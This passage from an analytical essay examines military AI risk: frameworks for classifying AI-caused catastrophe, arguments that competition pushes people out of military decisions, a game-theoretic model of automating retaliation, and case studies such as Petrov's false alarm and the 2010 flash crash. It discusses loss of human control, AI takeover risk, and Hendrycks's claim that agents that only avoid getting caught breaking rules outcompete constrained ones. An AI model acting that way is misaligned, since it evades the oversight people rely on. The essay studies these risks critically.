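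The loss-of-control label is useful because it raises the question of whether people could reverse a decision. It fits the military case less well because it describes only the relationship between people and their own machines. A general who would like to restore human approval may be able to do so and still refuse because the enemy has not done the same.

### Sorting by weapon instead

Maas and colleagues instead ask which military uses of AI could kill at least a million people. They focus on swarms of autonomous weapons and on AI connected with nuclear forces. They set aside far more capable future AI systems, though they think these could be especially dangerous in military hands.

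Maas and colleagues thought swarms were unlikely to reach that threshold soon, partly because of cost. They discussed an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that small killer drones might cost $100 each. If half of them failed, an attack with 100,000 casualties would need 200,000 drones, costing $20 million. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives $40 million. They cited estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, without the aircraft, and $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads. They concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically.

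They were less certain about a few special cases. Terrorists or states might use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, or to attack nuclear power plants and other infrastructure that whole regions depend on. A government determined to build enormous swarms could expand production quickly. A state without access to nuclear material might want drones even at a higher price.

AI connected with nuclear weapons had, in their view, a "significantly higher" potential for global catastrophe. They describe six ways it could make nuclear war more likely:

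- A state could let AI authorise launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict, or merely lead leaders to believe that the enemy can move faster, so that they decide in haste.
- Failures could spread from supporting systems, such as power grids and intelligence databases.
- AI-generated disinformation could distort what leaders believe during a crisis.
- AI could help hackers attack nuclear command and control.
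- AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, for example through naval drones that track submarines, so that a first strike looks more promising.

Only the first of these requires a machine with authority over nuclear weapons, and Maas and colleagues saw few states with serious interest in that. In the others, a president could make every decision personally and still start a nuclear war because AI had affected the time or information available. This limits how much protection a promise to keep a human in the loop can offer.

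Racing plays a small part in the chapter. Maas and colleagues mention it under the last of the six, as a reason states might neglect safety and field unreliable systems too early. They also list other factors that affect the danger, including how quickly a country's nuclear forces can launch, how old its command systems are, how well they resist hackers, whether rivals talk to each other, and luck.

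Finally, they borrow four terms for how nuclear escalation happens. Escalation is intentional if a state escalates knowingly to gain an advantage, and inadvertent if leaders use nuclear weapons because of incorrect information. It is accidental if human and machine failures lead to escalation without a properly informed decision, and catalytic if a third party provokes war by interfering with one side's command systems. The test case would be accidental. It would be inadvertent if a president had read the false report and ordered the strike, and catalytic if a hacker had planted the report. These distinctions matter because a human check could stop some accidental launches but does much less against a convincing false report.

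### One false alarm, seven answers

Only Hendrycks and colleagues work through this exact chain of events. The other rows of the table apply each scheme's definitions to it.

| Scheme | Category | Who is responsible | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Structure, with an accident as the trigger | Both governments, though neither controls the situation alone | More warning time and weaker incentives to strike first |
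| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Weaponization | Whoever builds and fields the weapon | Limits on which weapons may use AI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | All the competitors | Verified agreements; human control of nuclear launches |
| Critch and Russell, Type 6 | State weaponization | The state that built the system | AI-assisted mediation; shared control of powerful systems |
| Critch and Russell, Type 1 | Diffusion of responsibility | No one in particular | Norms for interacting systems and an institution to watch them |
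| UK government | Loss of control, if a general-purpose model is involved | Those who handed over the decision | Limits on what a model can operate; safety assessments; reliable shutdown |
| Maas and colleagues | Accidental escalation, and a global catastrophe only above a million deaths | Governments, commanders and suppliers | Red lines, better procurement, arms control and dialogue |

The schemes differ most in how they assign responsibility. The label "state weaponization" draws attention to the officials who paid for a machine that kills people and gave it permission to fire. An investigation after the war would reasonably begin with them. But the label also suggests that a state wanted to use its weapon, and neither state wanted this war.

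"Diffusion of responsibility" describes the interaction accurately but probably understates the governments' responsibility. A market crash may involve so many firms that no one can say whose program mattered most. This case involves two states, each with a chain of command and presumably a signed order authorising automatic fire. Neither controlled the other's system, but each could foresee that the other might have one.

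The practical differences are just as large. Someone who sees an accident will want a second sensor, someone who sees a loss of control will want a way to switch the system off, and someone who sees a race will want a treaty. An off switch helps little if the enemy's missiles are already in the air, and a treaty may take ten years. These remedies are compatible, and a sensible government would pursue all of them, starting with the sensor because it can add one without anyone's permission.

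### Is "race" the right word?

The best argument for the racing label is that it explains why careful people would build such a system. The other categories mostly describe what goes wrong once the system exists. An inspector looking for malicious officials or defective software might find neither until the day of the false alarm, whereas the rivalry and the shrinking warning times would have been visible for years. The label also explains why warnings alone might not help, since the leaders in the Overview's story understood the danger and automated anyway.

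It also identifies a risk that one government cannot remove alone. A state can improve its own sensors and train its own officers, but it remains exposed to a mistake by the other side's machine. Only an arrangement between the two states, formal or tacit, addresses that risk.

But "race" suggests a contest to build the best AI first, which is different from a contest to delegate more decisions to machines. A country with the most advanced AI might feel secure enough to keep people in charge, while a weaker rival automates its retaliation because it fears being disarmed in a first strike. A treaty that slowed AI research would do little about the weaker country's system, which might run on simple, decades-old software.

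Militaries also have reasons to automate that have little to do with a rival's AI. Crews let the Phalanx gun fire by itself because missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. Other weapons need autonomy because the enemy can jam a radio link. These pressures are still structural, since they come from having an enemy, but calling them an AI race misidentifies the cause.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that commanders will blame their machines for war crimes. A government that describes itself as trapped in a race can similarly blame its rival, even for a decision it made in peacetime with other options available. People who hear that there is a race may also conclude that they should try to win it. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly argue against that conclusion because technological superiority does not guarantee security, but their use of the word "race" makes this argument easier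 to miss.

The term "structural", used alongside "environmental" for this cause, is less vivid but more accurate. It covers short warning times and vulnerable forces as well as competition over AI, and it leaves open how much each contributes, which can be investigated. If armies would automate retaliation even against an enemy with no AI, competition over AI does not explain much, and governments would do better to worry about missile speed and whether their own forces could survive a first strike.

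## Why would competition push people out of military decisions?

The Overview claims that each army's use of AI gives its rivals a reason to delegate more, until people have lost decisions that nobody planned to give up. This is a larger claim than that some weapons must be automated for speed. A ship's gun fires by itself because an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to decide, and it would have to do so even against an enemy with no AI. The Overview bases its claim on the speed of combat and leaders' fear of defeat, while Hendrycks's March 2023 paper relies on natural selection.

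### The speed loop

Modern sensors collect more information than staff officers can read, so an army uses AI to pick out what matters. Its commanders can then act sooner, which leaves the enemy less time to respond. The enemy's officers cannot match that speed on their own, so they hand part of their work to AI as well, and combat speeds up again. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to continue until people can no longer follow the battle and have to let AI systems decide.

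Suppose two armies are shelling each other. Each needs ten minutes to find an enemy gun, check the target and approve the shot, and each moves its guns every nine minutes to avoid being hit. Then one army gives the finding and checking to software and cuts its time to four minutes. The other army does the same and starts moving its guns every three minutes. The first army is now too slow again, and the only delay left to remove is the officer's approval of each shot.

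The loop has limits. If software already decides in two seconds, cutting that to one gains little when a shell takes half a minute to land. According to a summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Paul Scharre, logistics also slow down physical warfare, whereas cyberattacks already move at machine speed. So the argument is most convincing for cyberwarfare and missile defence, and least convincing for the decision to go to war, which leaders usually have days or weeks to make unless they receive a warning of nuclear attack.

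Leaders could lose control of a war even if they kept the decision to start one. Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that forces that act faster than their political leaders can decide would be hard to restrain, as would the fighting be hard to end. A president might learn of a border clash only after both sides' machines had turned it into a battle.

The argument is much older than the Overview. *Moths to the Flame*, a book chapter on computers and war, illustrates it with the machine gun. A soldier decides to press the trigger but has much less control over the long, fast sequence of actions the gun then carries out. Commanders have to see, decide and act before the enemy does, so they find any gain in speed hard to refuse. In 2001, the US Army War College's quarterly published Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*.

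In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, asked how his country should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre, who quotes the question, adds that Chinese scholars were writing about a battlefield "singularity" and American ones about "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for humans to make the decisions. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He concluded that the usual safeguard, keeping humans in the loop, brings little benefit, and less as time goes on.

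*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that officers with the proper authority decide in advance what an autonomous system may do, with expert advice and no time pressure, and stay responsible for the result. This seems reasonable for situations they can foresee, such as a missile approaching a ship. It helps much less with a false alarm, because the system has then mistakenly detected a situation in which its commanders told it to fire.

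### Natural selection among weapons

Armies might also lose control without any time pressure. Hendrycks applies biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later generations must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, or even reproduction. Web browsers evolved in this sense, because users abandoned the slow ones and developers copied the good ones.

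Military AI could meet all three conditions for natural selection. Armies field different systems, some of which wait for human approval, and engineers build each new version from the last. The systems could also differ in fitness, which here means only how widely a system spreads. If systems that wait for approval do worse in exercises, armies will buy fewer of them.

The effect can be quick. Suppose half of all systems require approval and each of these leads to one successor, while each of the others leads to two. The share that requires approval falls from a half to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth, even though no official decided to remove people. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for such changes. Its simplest form sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Here the covariance is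 negative because systems that require approval spread more slowly. If requiring approval made systems more successful, the equation would predict that the share requiring it would grow.

The argument depends on whether human oversight reduces performance. Hendrycks thinks it usually will, which is why the overseers in his scenario eventually stop checking. He points out that developers have made a similar tradeoff before. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves and played far better, but nobody could read their reasoning in the same way. He also expects loosely constrained AI agents to outperform strictly constrained ones, since an agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

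Hendrycks names militaries alongside corporations as a source of competitive pressure and expects them to want their own specialised AI, but he develops this argument mainly with examples from advertising, software and board games. The choice of examples matters because a company that falls behind loses customers within months, while an army may go decades without fighting an equally strong opponent. Scharre observes that militaries are often slow to adapt because they lack this kind of feedback. Great powers are also few and can negotiate, and Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart natural selection.

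Delegation to AI could spread even if militaries get little feedback from combat, and even if it would lose wars. In peacetime, officials choose weapons by how well they perform in trials and how well their makers promote them. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread because it only appears useful. A system that acts without human approval might look excellent in a demonstration but fail against an enemy who has learned to deceive it.

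### Why a state can't simply stop

The security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make its rivals less safe, explains why leaders may not hold back even if they see all this coming.

The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, pointed out that making a rival less safe sometimes makes sense. It may deter the rival from attacking. But if the rival responds, both states end up paying for weapons that leave them no better protected, and they may even end up in a worse kind of war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared that France was doing so, and soldiers on both sides then suffered without either side gaining much.

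Automation could work in the same way. A state that speeds up its air defences may want only to protect its cities, but its neighbour sees forces that can act before the two governments have time to talk. If the neighbour also delegates more decisions to software, neither state gains an advantage, and each now depends on the other's software as well as its own. Unlike surplus tanks, which can be left parked, automated decision-making adds a risk every day, even if neither state intends to attack.

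### Ten percent against ninety-nine

Hendrycks and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how far such pressure could go. Leaders might estimate a 10 percent chance that more autonomous weapons would lead to losing control of superhuman AI, possibly causing human extinction, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they held back. Because people often see wars as struggles for survival, rational leaders might accept the 10 percent risk.

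Whether they should automate depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat, which the example doesn't specify. Let D be the harm of defeat to the leaders and E the harm of extinction. If automating removes the risk of defeat, its expected harm is 0.1E, while the expected harm of holding back is 0.99D. Automating is then the better choice when E is less than 9.9D. Leaders who think extinction is ten times as bad as defeat should hold back, even though they will almost certainly lose.

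The example also leaves out the rival's choice. The rival can automate too, and its mistakes could kill everyone just as easily. The calculation below adds a second state. It is only an illustration and does not come from the Overview. It assumes the following:

- If both states automate, or neither does, each has an even chance of defeat.
- If only one automates, it has a 1 percent chance of defeat and the other has a 99 percent chance.
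- Each state that automates creates a separate 10 percent risk of extinction, which makes 19 percent if both do.

The calculation counts defeat only in cases where humanity survives. For example, a state that holds back against an automated rival faces a 10 percent chance of extinction and, in the remaining 90 percent of cases, a 99 percent chance of defeat. Its expected loss is 0.1E + 0.891D, where E is the loss from extinction and D is the loss from defeat.

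| Expected cost to a state | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0.5D | 0.1E + 0.891D |
| State automates | 0.1E + 0.009D | 0.19E + 0.405D |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by automating as long as it considers extinction less than 4.91 times as bad as defeat (E < 4.91D). If the rival automates, that threshold rises to 5.4 times (E < 5.4D). But both states are worse off if they both automate than if they both hold back, provided they consider extinction more than half as bad as defeat (E > 0.5D). This includes everyone who thinks extinction is at least as bad as defeat.

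Suppose both governments think extinction is three times as bad as defeat. If the rival holds back, automating lowers a state's expected loss from 0.5D to about 0.31D. If the rival automates, automating lowers it from about 1.19D to 0.98D. So both automate, and each has an expected loss of 0.98D instead of the 0.5D it would have had if neither had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

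But this trap exists only if leaders think extinction is less than about five times as bad as defeat. If both think it is ten times as bad, holding back is the better choice for each state, whatever its rival does. If they think it is between 4.91 and 5.4 times as bad, each state's best choice is to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time.

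| Change to the assumptions | Against a rival that holds back, automate if E is below | Against a rival that automates, automate if E is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.91D | 5.4D |
| Each automating state creates a 1 percent extinction risk | 49.0D | 49.5D |
| Each creates a 20 percent extinction risk | 2.46D | 2.95D |
| A state that automates alone wins 70 percent of the time | 2.3D | 2.5D |
| War has only a 10 percent chance of happening, but the extinction risk exists in peacetime too | 0.49D | 0.54D |
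| The two states' systems would fail together, so the total extinction risk stays at 10 percent | 4.91D | Any value |

Whether automating makes sense depends heavily on the chance of war. Hendrycks and colleagues write of a 99 percent chance of losing a war, but the war may never happen. If its probability is one in ten, automating makes sense only for leaders who think extinction is roughly half as bad as defeat, and hardly anyone does. The original example therefore fits much better with a government that expects an attack than with one planning its forces in peacetime. Weakness might also invite an attack, which would raise the thresholds again.

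The last row of the table is the most worrying. If both armies use similar AI with similar flaws, a state adds no danger by automating after its rival has, so it may as well do so. Leaders who think extinction is a hundred times as bad as defeat would still both hold back if they trusted each other, but would automate if they thought the other side had. In that case, verification could be enough to solve the problem, because neither state would have a reason to cheat.

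### How leaders weigh defeat

For a country as a whole, extinction seems more than five times as bad as an ordinary defeat. Most defeated countries survive, and some prosper. Extinction would kill everyone the leaders are supposed to protect and prevent later generations from being born.

It may be different for the people in charge. A dictator who expects the victors to hang him loses his life either way, so for him E may be hardly greater than D. A population that expects genocide could reason similarly. The trap is therefore most plausible for a threatened regime or a people who believe they will not survive defeat, and fairly implausible for a secure democracy that thinks clearly about the odds.

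The Overview cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as a precedent, when the United States blockaded Cuba over Soviet nuclear missiles there. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even". He seems to have accepted that risk to avoid something much less serious than conquest. This is good evidence that leaders take such gambles, but Kennedy was risking nuclear war rather than extinction. He could also reconsider every day, which a leader who has delegated the decision to AI may not be able to do.

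Kennedy also did not know the full risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact when American ships dropped depth charges to force it to the surface. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. The case gives some support for keeping people in such decisions, but two of the three officers were ready to fire.

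A recent statement comes closer to the Overview's hypothetical. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems. He said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He gave no probabilities and was probably not thinking of extinction, but he was comparing the danger from a rival with the danger from the military's own AI, and he favoured speed.

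Leaders may also misjudge the risk. Danzig argues in a CNAS report that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control of new technologies. In the calculation above, leaders who think extinction is ten times as bad as defeat should automate if each automating state creates a 1 percent risk of extinction, but not if it creates a 20 percent risk. If they believe the risk is 1 percent when it is actually 20 percent, they will automate by mistake.

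They seem more likely to err in this direction because a rival's weapons appear in every intelligence briefing, while a malfunction that has never happened does not. Scharre adds that organisations under pressure to field something new can distort their own view of the risk, which sociologists have cited as one cause of the Challenger disaster. So governments might automate to a dangerous degree even if their own values should lead them not to. In that case, better testing and more candid risk estimates could help even without a treaty, though they would do little to stop leaders who understood the odds and automated anyway.

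### Don't generals want control?

Commanders generally want weapons that obey them, not a missile battery that might fire at an airliner. Officers who have spent their careers learning to command are also unlikely to give up that role lightly. Scharre accepts that militaries want trusted systems and effective control over their forces, and that they have strong bureaucratic reasons to field reliable equipment.

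Schedule pressure can lead military programmes to skip safety tests. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. To keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

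The Osprey's deadline came from the budget, not from a rival, so the case shows that militaries cut corners under pressure, but not that competition with another country causes this. Slow procurement does not prevent haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial concept to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Militaries also tolerate accidents that most employers would not. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents made up nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. But an officer who accepts that training flights sometimes crash may not accept a fault that could start a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but that arms racing and miscalculation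 still make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

Another objection is that an army that delegates too much to AI may lose. Work's question assumed that a fast, bad decision could beat a slower, better one. That is often true in a gunfight, but speed doesn't help an army that attacks decoys or walks into a trap. Scharre thought in 2021 that people and machines together would make the best decisions, given the limits of AI at the time.

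The war in Ukraine gives this objection some support. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, describe how a small Ukrainian force used naval drones to keep Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water. Teams of operators and engineers used data from each engagement to change the drones' hulls, payloads and software. On this account, the advantage came from changes made between battles rather than faster decisions during them. If so, the loop puts less pressure on militaries to remove people than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because people can still do the work that matters most.

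Past predictions also call for some caution. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (2015), Herr wrote that analysts had been predicting since the 1960s that human performance would soon matter much less in combat, and he thought they were wrong. But those analysts were writing about machines that could not plan. Scharre's combined system includes people because they add something, and they may add less as AI improves. Keeping them would then need a different justification, such as accountability or insurance against a rare disaster, which an army under fire may not find persuasive.

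### Is it an arms race at all?

Several writers who take these dangers seriously reject the term "arms race". Scharre uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which rival states raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10 percent and could reach 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In the later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition", won by whichever military learns to use the technology.

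According to a 2019 summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, objected that the term "arms race" is inaccurate and may itself be dangerous. AI is a family of technologies with many civilian uses, and an army can't stockpile it like missiles. CEPA, a think tank, makes the related point that the leading AI companies pursue profit and do not build weapons.

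By Wallace's definition, Scharre and Roff seem right. But military spending is a poor measure of the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A navy can remove a person from a decision by changing a setting, and may even spend less on salaries as a result. Two states could hand over most of their military decisions to AI while their budgets stayed flat.

Scharre allows for this. Biologists use "arms race" for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other, and he thinks a similar "arms race in speed" could leave every state less secure. He and the Overview largely agree about the mechanism, but he still worries that if officials keep saying there is a race, other states may skip tests to keep up.

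Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a race helps create one, because each government treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and invests more in response. They also expect officials in a race to delegate too much to AI agents for speed. They see an early sign of this in Ukraine, where drones find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But jamming also gives militaries a reason to build such drones, whether or not anyone talks of a race.

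### Racing, sabotage or agreement

By 2025 the debate had moved toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every mental task. Some officials and company leaders argued that the United States must build it before China does. They feared that whoever controlled it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country.

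Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this reasoning as a game and then try to change the result. In the version that favours racing, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets nothing. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They lower the score for mutual racing to 1, because haste increases the risks of AI takeover, preventive war and nuclear instability. They lower the score for racing alone to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project.

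They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. With these numbers, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. If the rival holds back, both choices earn 3 points. If the rival races, racing earns 1 point and holding back earns nothing. A government relying only on this table would probably still race.

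Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better arguments are not in the table. They argue that a country's choice affects its rival's. If the United States races, China has more reason to race, and in 2025 they saw little evidence that it was already doing so. They also note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen the case for restraint. This is again the comparison between E and D, which probably matters more than anything else in the game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

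The Overview called for cooperation, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten to disable any rival's project to build superintelligent AI. They would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keep physical attacks as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing ahead.

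Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. If companies learned to stop sabotage and cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there, and the conflict could become nuclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements with verification and penalties, and point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War.

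Even if the threat of sabotage worked, it would do little to prevent the loss of control that the Overview describes in armies. A state can threaten to disable a rival's largest data centre, but the software that replaces an officer in an air-defence battery may be ordinary and run on the battery's own computers.

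## How could automated retaliation turn an error into a war?

Warning systems often produce false alarms, but almost none lead to fighting. Whether a false alarm could start a war depends on what the sensor can trigger, how the enemy's systems respond, and whether anyone has time to notice the mistake.

### The chain of events

Once two governments have authorised their fleets' systems to retaliate automatically, a single error can start a flash war. For example, the first fleet's system might mistake a radar echo for a missile and fire in response. The second fleet's system then detects a real missile and retaliates. An officer in the first fleet may discover that the original echo was false, but by then the missiles are already in the air. Better sensors can prevent the initial error, but they can't end the war once it has started, because both systems are then responding to real missiles.

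The Overview's version has four conditions: both sides retaliate automatically, each response quickly sets off the next (engineers call this tight coupling), nothing pauses the fighting, and people cannot see how the systems reach their decisions. The first three all seem necessary. If officers in the second fleet had to approve the response, they might have lost a ship, but they could contact the other side before answering. They could also do this if each system had to wait an hour before firing, and both sides could do it during a pause that each respected.

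Opacity seems less essential, because in a war that lasts ten minutes nobody would have time to study even a perfectly clear program. Opacity matters mainly if there is a pause, because it affects how long the pause has to be.

AI could also make the first error less likely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is failing. But Agahi warns that a system that is good at detecting launches may still lack the political context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

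### What the MonsterMind leak established

Hendrycks and colleagues support the argument with a leak, a near miss and a stock market crash. They cite the leak, about the US National Security Agency (NSA) program MonsterMind, as evidence that there is "already willingness to let computer systems retaliate automatically".

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked NSA documents the year before, told Wired magazine that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind, which would recognise the traffic patterns of a foreign cyberattack and block it without waiting for a person. Accounts agree fairly well on the blocking but differ on whether the program would hit back. James Bamford wrote in his profile of Snowden, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), that MonsterMind "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement".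 Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, also for Wired, wrote only that engineers could one day design it to do so. Snowden had not specified whether a counterstrike would disable the attacking computer or just the malicious tools on it.

Zetter also thought it was unclear whether MonsterMind existed, and the NSA would not answer her questions. Reports also differ on the source of the story. SecurityWeek attributed it to a leaked document, while The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* attributed it to interviews with Snowden.

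Hendrycks and colleagues carefully present automatic counterattack as a suggestion about the future, but that is weak evidence that anyone is willing to use it now. A better example might be Plan X, a five-year, $110 million DARPA cyberwarfare programme that Zetter compares with MonsterMind. The Washington Post reported in 2012 that one of the programme's goals was a system that could launch pre-programmed responses on its own.

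Snowden mainly worried that the system would hit the wrong target. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". Matt Blaze, a cryptographer, replied that nobody would build such a system without knowing that attackers hide behind other people's computers. He is probably right, but designers who know about the problem may not have solved it.

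### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear launch?

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre near Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites showed no launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

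He had several reasons. He thought a sudden attack was unlikely, even at such a tense time, and expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable. Investigators reportedly found later that its software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

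According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Soviet protocol required officers to treat such an alarm as a real attack, and a nuclear counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes nearly all of this. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, as alarms fairly regularly did, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. Podvig thinks officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway.

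Even if they had believed it, they could not simply have launched. In the late 1960s Soviet planners had considered launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles based on sensor data before any enemy warhead lands. They rejected it because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, and because Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late to allow much time for a decision. They planned instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived.

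In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels, and would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig therefore judged a catastrophe in 1983 "extremely unlikely". Chatham House, a British institute, gives Petrov more credit for calming the situation, but it also identifies the preliminary command as the step his report may have prevented. Neither account supports the claim that a launch was likely.

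Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary and drawn mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The system could technically have launched on warning, and frightened leaders may depart from procedure. Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control, but that depends on which decisions the AI controlled. A computer had already classified the signal as an attack and sent the alarm upward without human approval. If a second computer had replaced Petrov and confirmed the alarm, the General Staff would still have been waiting for explosions before retaliating. The danger would have come from also automating the final decision and eliminating that wait.

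Other Soviet incidents are better evidence for keeping people involved. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how the system worked. Every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the projected impact.

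In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. If copies of the same program had been running the centres instead, they would presumably all have carried it out.

### Five seconds in May 2010

The stock market case is the Overview's only example of automated systems making things worse by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted a summary of their findings.

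Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took twenty minutes, while an earlier one of that size had taken the company more than five hours.

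High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. With few other buyers, they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

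At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. Nobody had yet found or fixed the cause, and the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were recovering.

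The pause did not help everywhere. Many trading firms had built pauses into their own systems, which now stopped trading one after another. That left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers, and a few sold for a penny or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

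Hendrycks and colleagues write that the trading programs amplified "ordinary market fluctuations". The regulators, however, described an unusually turbulent day and an exceptionally large sale that a person had ordered, so the programs did not cause the crash on their own.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

War has no exchange that can stop both sides at once, and the crash suggests that separate safeguards for each army might make matters worse. A pause across the whole E-Mini market calmed it, but the pauses that firms made separately left the market for individual shares worse off. An army that stopped firing on its own would be even worse off than those firms, since it could lose its weapons while it waited. Commanders would therefore be tempted to set a very high threshold for a pause or to have no pause at all.

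The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that evening, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Markets have another stabilising force that wars mostly lack, because a share that suddenly becomes cheap attracts buyers, who push the price back up. An attack mainly gives the victim a reason to hit back, although fear of something worse can hold the victim back.

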